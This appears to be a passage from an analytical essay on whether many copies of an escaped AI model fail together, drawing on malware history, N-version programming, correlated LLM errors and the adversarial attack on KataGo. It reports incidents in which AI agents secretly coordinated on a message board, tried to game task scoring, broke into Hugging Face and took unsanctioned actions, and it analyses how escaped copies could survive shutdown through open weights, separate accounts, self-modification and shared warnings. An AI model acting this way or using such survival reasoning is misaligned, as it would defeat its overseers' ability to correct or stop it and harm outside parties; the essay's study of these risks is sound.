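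Defenders exploited the formula that every copy shared, which affected copies around the world at once but didn't remove any. A WannaCry copy shut down when it reached a domain that defenders owned, whereas a Conficker copy kept waiting for instructions. Somebody still had to clean each machine, and Conficker made this harder by switching off Windows updates and blocking security websites.

Installing the patch did not remove a worm already on the machine either. It only stopped new copies from entering through the flaw. Mackenzie notes that a computer infected with WannaCry could still attack others after its owner patched it.

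Conficker infections peaked around the end of 2010, about two years after Microsoft released the patch. Asghari and colleagues found that the number then fell by 37% a year in the median country, 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected in 2014. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

The decline was smooth almost everywhere, which led Asghari and colleagues to conclude that owners cleaned up their machines at different times. Several countries had national programmes to warn and help the owners of infected machines, but infections did not fall detectably faster there. The copies were nearly identical, but they behaved almost like independent founders during the clean-up because each one's removal depended on a different owner.

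Nobody was trying very hard to remove Conficker by then. Its authors had lost control of it, and internet providers may have decided that removing it was no longer worth their customers' time. People would probably try harder to remove an AI system that was still active, so the 37% rate is better evidence about software that people mostly ignore than about software they are urgently trying to remove.

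### How the countermeasure arrives

WannaCry and Conficker both consisted of nearly identical copies with a weakness that defenders understood. Their fates differed mainly because WannaCry's copies fetched the countermeasure automatically, while the clean-up of Conficker depended on the decisions of millions of people. A shared weakness makes copies fail together only to the extent that somebody can deliver the countermeasure to them, so one that reaches 99% of a million copies still leaves 10,000.

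In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so machines that were switched off or offline during that time escaped, although they had the same software. Many of the crashed machines could not download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time over days.

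AI agents that all fetch their instructions from one website resemble WannaCry in this respect, while copies that accept no messages are closer to Conficker.

### Programs that different people write

Owners of critical systems have long tried to avoid shared failures by using different programs for the same task. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

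In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

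Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Different people could easily make some of the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them.

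When some inputs are harder than others, joint failures are more common than they would be if failures were independent, even if the programmers never influence each other. The difficulty of the input has the same effect as a shared *p* among founders. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on it but never fails on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 100 million, but they actually do so on one in 100,000.

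Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had been fairly cautious in the original paper, writing that their result applied to one small program and might not extend to others, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though less so than the theory of independent failures predicts.

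Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the 1986 specification to 23 language models, working in five harnesses, and asked each model for one version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
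| Programmers | Students | AI models |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Random inputs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

Changing the language or the harness often didn't change which inputs the programs failed on. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs tested whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

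It is hard to tell whether such mistakes come from the programmers or the specification, because the programmers in each experiment all worked from the same specification. Knight and Leveson thought theirs was clear and blamed the difficulty of the problem. Ron and colleagues traced some of the rarer failures to an ambiguity in their specification. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect the shared specification, but there are no known published studies that test this.

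Using several versions still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and counted a failure when at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. But the groups that failed at least once failed 416 times on average, very close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed nearly all the mistakes peculiar to one program but left a mistake that many of them shared.

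Escaped copies have an easier task than a voting system, because they need only one survivor rather than a correct majority. A single input could stop three different models only if all three shared a weakness. But the inputs in these experiments were random, and defenders would choose theirs. If a few hundred inputs in a million defeat many different programs, a defender who knows about the shared mistake can use one of those inputs every time.

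## How closely copies of one AI model fail together

Copies of one AI model should be easy to stop together if their shared weights give them the same weaknesses. Researchers who combine AI agents into teams have tested a version of this idea. They hope the copies will correct each other's mistakes, as a crowd of people often does, but this works only if the copies make different mistakes. So the researchers give many copies the same questions and count how often the copies are wrong together.

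### Ten copies in a prediction market

In a prediction market, people bet on which of several answers is right, and the price of a bet on each answer shows how likely the crowd thinks that answer is. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran such markets with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions, and each offered one true answer and one false one. Ten copies took turns betting for three rounds per question, and each could see the current price.

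A copy working alone was wrong on about 30% of the questions, and the correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. With these figures, a copy has a 79% chance of being wrong when another copy is wrong, and a 9% chance when the other is right. Ten independent copies would all be wrong on about one question in 170,000. With a correlation of 0.70, they would all be wrong on about one in seven, assuming that error rates across questions follow a beta distribution.

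The ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by Kish's formula. The market picked the true answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all right between 66% and 70% of the time, and the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

Some of this agreement might come from the price, since a copy that sees the others favour an answer may follow them. But when each copy answered alone in separate runs, the correlation for Llama was still 0.59. For three other models of similar size, it was 0.61 (Qwen2.5), 0.68 (GLM-4) and 0.83 (Mistral). The price therefore explains at most a small part of the agreement, and copies that never interact still make many of the same mistakes.

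### Why copies agree without communicating

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured where the agreement comes from. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered each of 529 questions about 350 times.

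Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, then split each error into the model's average error on that question and the remainder. If the true answer is 1,000 and a model's answers centre on 100,000, its copies share an error of two powers of ten, and chance moves each copy's answer a little above or below 100,000. In the median model, the average error on each question accounted for 91% of the variation in errors.

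The remainders had almost no correlation between copies in the same team, from −0.01 to 0.03 depending on the model. Copies were therefore conditionally independent given the question, like tosses of the same coin with an unknown bias. Averaging could remove only the remainders, so the error of a thirty-copy team was a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If the copies' errors had also been centred on zero for each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

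This kind of correlation depends on both the model and the questions. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each question on a test right, its copies' errors are uncorrelated, because every question is equally hard and one copy's answer doesn't help predict another's. If the model instead always gets the same 70% of the questions right and the other 30% wrong, the correlation is 1, even though the weights and average score are the same. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw some of this dependence in practice, with a median correlation of 0.89 on questions from a school science competition and 0.76 on a set of only 15 questions about counting objects in containers.

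Copies will also seem to fail together if the answer key is wrong. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, avoided this problem by writing short memos about fictional companies himself. He had a small model of Anthropic's Haiku class work out each company's total revenue from three figures, which always combined to exactly one right answer. When different copies read the same memo, their errors had a correlation of 0.72.

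Bara then tested what happens if someone ignores this correlation. Each memo gave a revenue figure that differed somewhat from the company's true revenue, as a real source might. A range calculated from one report contained the true revenue 94% of the time, close to the intended 95%. When Bara combined 32 reports on the same memo as if they were independent, the range became much narrower and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. Combining the reports could not correct the memo's own error, and the copies shared most of their reading errors.

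When 16 copies each read a different memo about the same company, the range calculated by treating their reports as independent contained the true revenue 93% of the time, close to the intended rate. In this task, copies with the same weights erred together when they had the same input, but their errors were nearly independent when their inputs differed.

### Making copies less alike

The simplest way to make copies differ is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each word. In Begin and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly affected accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from about 70% to 62%. Some of this drop in correlation came from random mistakes on questions the copies would otherwise have answered correctly.

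Assigning roles worked about as well. Begin and colleagues gave each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Ten copies were then worth about two independent forecasters instead of 1.6. Mixing four models from different developers worked slightly better, with a correlation of 0.40 between different models.

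Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to *preference training*, which trains a model to favour the kind of answer that people or other models preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open-weight model family, before and after this training. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. It rose more in another pair of models, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the one without preference training scored barely better than guessing, and guesses are naturally uncorrelated.

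Preference training probably acts like a lower temperature. A model that gave one answer 70% of the time before this training may give it 95% of the time afterward, so its copies agree more often, whether that answer is right or wrong. Llama had a correlation of 0.36 before any such training. Most widely used models have had some preference training, so their copies probably behave more alike than copies of the raw models would.

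Getting copies to disagree more doesn't necessarily make a team more accurate. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 spread the copies' estimates about four times as widely but changed the team's error by only about 1%. Letting copies read and discuss each other's answers reduced disagreement by 93% and left the average error on each question unchanged.

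A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made of copies of each model. But the mixed team did no better than a team of copies of its best member, and none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about variety. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. Two agents with different models and roles scored 67.7% when they voted, against 65.3% for sixteen identical agents. It took eight agents that differed only in their roles, or four that differed only in their models, to match the sixteen identical agents.

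Yang and colleagues averaged the score for identical agents over the three models, so a mixed team may have done better partly because it included a stronger model. They also measured variety by how similar the agents' written reasoning was. By that measure, identical agents provided about 1.2 separate lines of reasoning on a set of science questions, and fully varied agents provided about 1.5. However, agents that reason in different words can still reach the same wrong answer.

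Mixing would probably help an escaped population more than it helps these teams, because a weak member lowers a team's average but does little harm to a population that needs only one survivor.

### Different models share mistakes too

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

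Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore be growing more alike in the mistakes they still make. It is also possible that accurate models instead miss only the hardest or most misleading questions, and that these tend to have one tempting wrong answer.

Some of those questions are faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in an earlier comparison got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On one of the 160, all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six more, 36 models agreed on a wrong answer. These near-unanimous answers turned out to reflect flaws in the test, not in the models.

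Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use AI models to choose whom to interview. Each employer picked one of 20 models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the models' choices had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview from any of 20 employers. In the simulation, about 20% received none, which is what between five and six independent employers would produce. Some applicants no doubt deserved rejection everywhere, and two employers could pick the same model. Even so, this is one of the few results that bear directly on the chance of at least one success, and it shows that different models can offer far fewer independent chances than there are models.

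Larger commercial models share errors as well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. But the events themselves can cause such a correlation. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss. The human range also comes from other research, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than these figures suggest.

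Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, ten sets of questions, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they estimated how often the two would give the same wrong answer by chance, accounting for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the most agreement possible, the average was about 0.14.

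Pairs of models whose writing had similar patterns shared more errors. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by how much space a compression program saved when it stored two models' answers together. The score fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. A company could use this test to choose a second model to check the first. However, the relationship is weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

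The score of 0.14 is low partly because the correction for tempting answers removes much of what nearly all models get wrong. A defender would most like to find those shared mistakes, because one input that triggers them could work against many models.

The error correlations in the table come from different tasks and different definitions of error, so differences between rows mean little. The difference between copies and different models within a row is more informative.

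| Study | Models | Task | Copies of one model | Different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Begin and colleagues | Four, with 7–9 billion parameters | Choosing between a true and a false answer | 0.59–0.83 | 0.40 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Fifteen, with 3–72 billion parameters | Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Bara | One small Haiku-class model | Working out revenue from a memo | 0.72 | Not measured |
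| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Forecasting events | Not measured | 0.77 |

Replacing a copy with a different model lowered the average correlation by about 42% in Begin and colleagues' tests (from 0.68 to 0.40) and by about 35% in Fortuna and Bertalanič's. Most of the shared error therefore did not depend on identical weights. Similar training data or questions that are hard for any model could explain this.

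### From wrong answers to survival

These studies support one premise of the argument for counting copies as a single founder. Copies with the same weights usually respond to the same input in the same way, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make most of the others fail. Whether the copies are also lost together is a separate question, because a wrong answer rarely causes the loss of a copy, and many causes of loss lie outside the model.

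Copies in these tests also received the same input, usually with the same instructions and no memory of earlier work. Escaped copies would have different inputs and memories, and agents have diverged in real incidents. Bara's result with separate memos suggests that such differences could remove much of the correlation, though it could return as soon as defenders sent every copy the same message.

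Using 0.70 in the founder formula as the correlation between copies' survival would also be a mistake, because that number depends on the mix of easy and hard questions in the test. The correlation for survival would depend instead on the mix of conditions the copies might face, such as whether defenders find a disabling input and can deliver it. Nobody knows how likely each condition is, and results from a quiz about popular misconceptions don't help estimate those likelihoods.

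Even if 0.70 were the right correlation, "1.4 independent forecasters" couldn't be read as a number of founders, because Kish's formula is about averages, and a population survives if even one lineage does. If a thousand copies each have a 1% chance of leaving a surviving lineage, with a correlation of 0.70, the chance that at least one lineage survives is 3.9% in the beta model, the same as for about four independent founders. In the all-or-nothing model it is 1.4%, the same as for about 1.4 founders, which matches Kish's formula.

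Most of the models were small by current standards. Begin and colleagues tested nothing larger than 70 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the longer reasoning that some of their models can do before answering. A larger model would get fewer of these questions wrong, but it isn't clear whether its copies would agree more or less on the ones it missed. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to expect more agreement, at least between different models.

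Nobody chose the questions in these tests to defeat a particular model, either. A weakness that defenders could find by searching might therefore come up too rarely to affect the correlation, as with the random inputs in the N-version experiments.

### The strategy that beat KataGo

The best-known example of such a search comes from the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022 and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. Training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

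The attacking program lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, sometimes until the last move.

KataGo's weights were the same in every game, so each game in effect tested another copy. When KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, it lost all 1,048 games. When it examined about 4,000 possible continuations before each move, which made it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 1,007 of 1,052. At ten million continuations per move, which took over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 36 of 50. In a population of KataGo copies, some would therefore have survived one attempt, but few would have survived several.

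The attack worked much less well on other programs. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs that play better than humans. An attack on the newest version of KataGo also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not a much earlier one, so different versions of KataGo had different weaknesses.

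That protection ended once a person understood the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the recorded games and learned to make the ring himself. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other people used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The programs had different weights but shared a weakness, and a human could adapt the attack to each of them, which the attacking program could not do.

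From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring was already forming. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo examined only 32 continuations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, with about 50% more computing power, and it won 47% of 400 games against the retrained KataGo, which was examining about 4,000 continuations per move. The attacker still relied on the ring, in a slightly different form.

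In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three more thorough defences: practice on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker that trained against the defended program. When the paper was published in April 2025, nobody had shown how to make a Go program withstand an opponent that keeps adapting.

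Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so an attacker can play against a program millions of times and see exactly what works. Defenders testing inputs on their own copy of an escaped model would have a harder time judging success, because the inputs would also have to reach the escaped copies.

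## What ties the fates of AI copies together and what separates them

Many copies of an AI model could fail at once because of a weakness in their weights, or because they depend on other things they share, such as the same company for computing power, the same account for money or the same program for their tools. The argument for counting a thousand copies as one founder assumes that they fail mainly through weaknesses in the model. If they fail mainly through other shared dependencies, two copies that rely on different resources may have unrelated fates despite having the same weights, and agents with different weights may fail together because they rely on the same resources.

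### The Hugging Face incident

The best record of many copies acting at once comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. To test how well its models could exploit software flaws, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software. About 700 of those later took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

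In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events for METR, which evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used AI agents to read most of this material and found that the agents made mistakes, so the finer details are less certain than the totals.

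About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% or so ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off. About a tenth of the agents on the message board ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so these agents seem to have been roughly half as likely to join as the others, although they may also have had different tasks or starting times.

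Copies with the same opportunity mostly made the same choice. Of the 533 agents that were still active when the attack began and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined. Only 700 of all 1,200 agents joined, but many of the other 500 had probably finished their runs before the attack began. One agent described the activity as malicious and stayed out.

A message board made it possible for the agents to join, but most did so because their similar tasks gave them similar aims, not because other agents told them to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about how OpenAI would score their tasks, and only 25 as having an assignment from another agent.

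Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. Nobody has established why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and began shutting the model down. As far as anyone knows, none of these events relied on a weakness in the weights. The agents stopped or lost access at the same time because they shared servers, stolen credentials and an operator.

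### What can stop many copies at once

A weakness in the weights exposes every copy that defenders can send an input to, wherever it runs. But shared weights can help copies recover. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service that agents had been using to exchange messages, which erased an earlier message board. On 8 July agents set up two new boards within about five hours, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. OpenAI reports that the model had been in training while agents were using such a board. Removing what copies have built may therefore achieve little if their weights lead them to build it again.

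A flaw in the *harness or instructions* affects the copies that use them, including agents running on different models. If a harness relies on a security certificate that expires at midnight, every agent using that harness may stop then, even if defenders do nothing. Harnesses and instructions also affect how copies behave. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the harness and instructions of OpenAI's public products. Two groups of copies with the same weights could therefore face very different risks of attracting attention.

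A *model provider*, meaning a company that runs a model for others, can stop all the agents that send it their requests, but only if it knows that something is wrong. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 27 June, traced it to a test, and decided the test could continue. It identified the problem on 20 July and took five days to stop all training and use of the internal model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had seen little use. If a company can overlook a version of its own model for nine days, other defenders are likely to overlook some copies too.

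A *hosting company* can remove every copy on its machines, whichever models they run, and so can a fault in its equipment. The agents that stopped on 12 July included large parts of two batches that had started at different times, so a common time limit is unlikely to be the reason. A cause in the servers would explain why both batches stopped together.

A shared *source of money* ties copies together. If a thousand copies rent machines through one account, a bank can stop them all by freezing it, but if each copy has its own account, the bank has to find every one. In OpenAI's tests, each agent had its own budget, so agents ran out at different times and one agent's shortage didn't end the project. One agent with little left passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer continued the work.

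*Recognisable behaviour* makes copies easier to find. OpenAI's agents began their messages with the same two letters, a habit that newcomers picked up from the board. OpenAI searched its records for those letters together with the board's address, and the agents it found had written well over 95% of the messages. A hosting company could search its customers' activity in a similar way. The search would miss a copy on a private machine whose records nobody examines, and it might miss an agent that changed its habits.

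A *common public response* can affect copies that share nothing else. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played senior US officials who had to advise the president after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. In a real emergency like this, one government decision could affect every copy in the country. One copy could also endanger all the others by doing something that prompted a search for them.

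These causes overlap, so a copy survives only if it avoids every one that could affect it. Suppose two hosting companies each run 500 copies, half on harness A and half on harness B. If one company removes its copies and a flaw disables one harness, 250 copies are left. All thousand had the same weights, but which ones survived depended on where they ran and which harness they used.

### A provider's servers or open weights

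OpenAI's agents sent commands to machines at several other companies, but the model ran on OpenAI's servers. When OpenAI stopped running the model, every agent stopped, whatever machines it had reached. If the weights had been public and agents had installed them elsewhere, OpenAI could not have stopped those copies.

The table compares an agent that sends its requests to a provider against a copy that runs open weights on a machine it has taken over.

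| Event | Agent that uses a provider's model | Copy that runs open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider withdraws the model | Stops, unless it can switch to another | Keeps running |
| The owner wipes the machine | Loses its harness and memory there | Loses its weights, harness and memory there |
| The machine loses its internet connection | Stops | Keeps running but cannot spread |
| Defenders find a disabling input | The provider can add it to every request it identifies | Defenders have to deliver it to each machine |
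| A payment fails | Stops when the provider closes the account | Keeps running if it pays for nothing |

A provider also has records of what its customers' agents send, which helps it find the agents it wants to stop. If it can't identify the escaped agents from those records, it could withdraw the model altogether, but that would harm everyone who relies on it. OpenAI didn't face this problem with its internal model, because only a few of its own staff used it.

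Open weights make a disabling input easier to find but harder to use. Anyone can download the model and test inputs on it, so thousands of researchers could search at once. Far fewer people have access to a closed model's weights, but the provider could apply any disabling input they found to all its traffic within minutes.

Stolen weights fall between these cases. A copy that takes a closed model's weights to another machine no longer depends on the provider, but the developer can still test the same weights. Few other people have the weights, so if defenders remove every copy, a stranger can't restart the population as easily as they could with an open-weight model.

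### What makes copies differ

*Random sampling* can lead copies of one model to different choices, and a cybersecurity test at AISI, the British institute behind *RepliBench*, shows how much could depend on such differences. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in the test took sustained action against real people and organisations in late July 2026. The institute had given them open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs, and no evidence that anyone was harmed.

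The 8% rate covers all 122 runs, which were spread across seven models, so it isn't the rate for any one model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. If each model had the same number of runs, Mythos 5 had about 17 and may have gone out of bounds in as many as nine, which would split its runs almost evenly between those that went out of bounds and those that didn't. The actual number of runs per model could be quite different.

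Chance may not explain all of the variation between runs either. The runs covered two different challenges, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison 2026), and one may have been more likely to prompt unsanctioned behaviour. AISI had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI acknowledges that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. The test is therefore good evidence that some runs involve serious unsanctioned behaviour while others do not, but weak evidence about how often copies with exactly the same task and instructions would differ.

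Even if copies vary by chance, their fates may still be linked. AISI noticed unusual network traffic, declared an incident and ended the tests it was running, although most runs had stayed within bounds. The founder formula also applies to this risk. If each of a hundred copies independently has a 1% chance of exposing the whole population, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Adding copies under one operator therefore raises the chance of losing them all.

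Differences in *tasks and memories* greatly affected which agents at OpenAI used the message board. The test contained 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal trials, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to look for help, so it was less likely to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to take part. These differences help explain why only about 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents used the board, even though nearly all of those active when the attack began joined it.

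Escaped copies would probably have more varied tasks and memories than agents in one test. This variation would protect them from failing together when the cause depends on what a copy is doing, such as a trap that catches only copies looking for money. It would do little to protect them from a weakness that appears under almost any instructions.

*Different hosts and jurisdictions* protect copies from a single administrator or court. The chain of copies that Air and colleagues started in Canada reached three other countries in under three hours, probably before a court in any of them could have issued an order. But machines in four countries may belong to the same cloud company, and companies can cooperate without waiting for a court. Running on several companies' machines gave OpenAI's agents little protection once Hugging Face knew whom to contact. It locked the agents out and contacted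 Modal, another cloud company, to get them removed from a customer's system there.

Fine-tuning may remove one weakness but leave a descendant tied to its parent in other ways. OpenAI could stop models derived from its internal model because it controlled those too. Replacing a model also doesn't necessarily end what its copies began, because a different model can use what they left behind without inheriting their weights. On 19 July, agents running a separate internal model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the service that supplied software.

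*Self-modification* could let copies escape a countermeasure that works on the original. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows this in a simulation of simple controllers that steer towards food. Halfway through, the simulation reversed the meaning of a sensor. Controllers that could not change kept steering away from the food, while a population that made slightly altered copies developed a new response. These controllers had only 20 parameters, and a useful change to a model with billions of parameters would be much harder to find by chance. An AI agent could more easily rewrite its harness or instructions, which takes little computing power.

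Self-modification makes copies independent only if they change in different ways. If one copy finds a filter that blocks a disabling input and sends the filter to all the others, they all become resistant, but they also acquire any flaw in the filter.

### Messages between copies

OpenAI's agents used their message board to spread both dangerous experiments and warnings about them. On the evening of 9 July, several were trying a risky technique on the system that carried out their commands. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five minutes over the surrounding 16 hours. Another agent then told the rest to stop trying the technique. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it had caused the seven agents to stop. Without messages, though, fewer agents would have known about the technique, and none could have warned the others.

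When one agent failed to return after a different experiment, others warned everyone within about ten minutes not to repeat it. Agents also recruited volunteers with little budget left to take such risks, and some volunteers wrote that the results would help the others even though they would gain nothing themselves. Escaped copies that cooperated like this could lose a few members to learn which inputs were dangerous. Defenders who tried a disabling input on ten copies before using it widely might give the rest time to block it.

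A mistake also spread through the same message board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing their tasks properly. They concluded from a published description of the test that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so those answers would have earned full marks. They passed the conclusion on to newcomers, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check.

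Copies can also mislead each other about danger. The computers that ran the agents' tools occasionally reset, sometimes in waves. After two large waves, one agent predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to speed up their plans. No reset came at the predicted time. If escaped copies all moved to new machines at once because of a false alarm, they might attract attention.

In one experiment with simulated markets, the effect of shared information depended heavily on whether it was true. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, filled a market with AI traders that all ran the same model. The traders could see an estimate of an asset's true value and read the same market commentary. When the commentary was mixed, every trade by the three models tested moved the price towards the true value. When all the comments claimed that the estimate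 was 25–30% too high, Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. At worst, the average gap between price and value grew to five to seven times its usual size.

More traders helped in the first case and did harm in the second. Ross and colleagues explain that adding agents averages out only the errors they don't share, and that a false message sent to every agent pushes them all towards the same error. Kish's formula follows the same reasoning.

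Defenders could deliberately post false messages, since anyone with access to OpenAI's board could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages, a small share of the traffic. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signing would make it harder for defenders to pose as a trusted copy but would not stop an agent from spreading its own mistakes.

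Coordination can also make copies act less alike. One agent on the board complained that too many were duplicating each other's work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Escaped copies could use such assignments to spread out, but they would then depend on their coordinators. All eleven agents that an AI analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity dropped sharply afterwards. Many other agents stopped at the same time, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of losing the coordinators.

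Defenders can find, read and close a channel that copies share. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A copy that never reads messages would not notice such a closure, and defenders could not use the channel to send it a disabling input, but it would also miss every warning. Whether communication helps a population last probably depends on whether warnings reach most copies before the countermeasure does.

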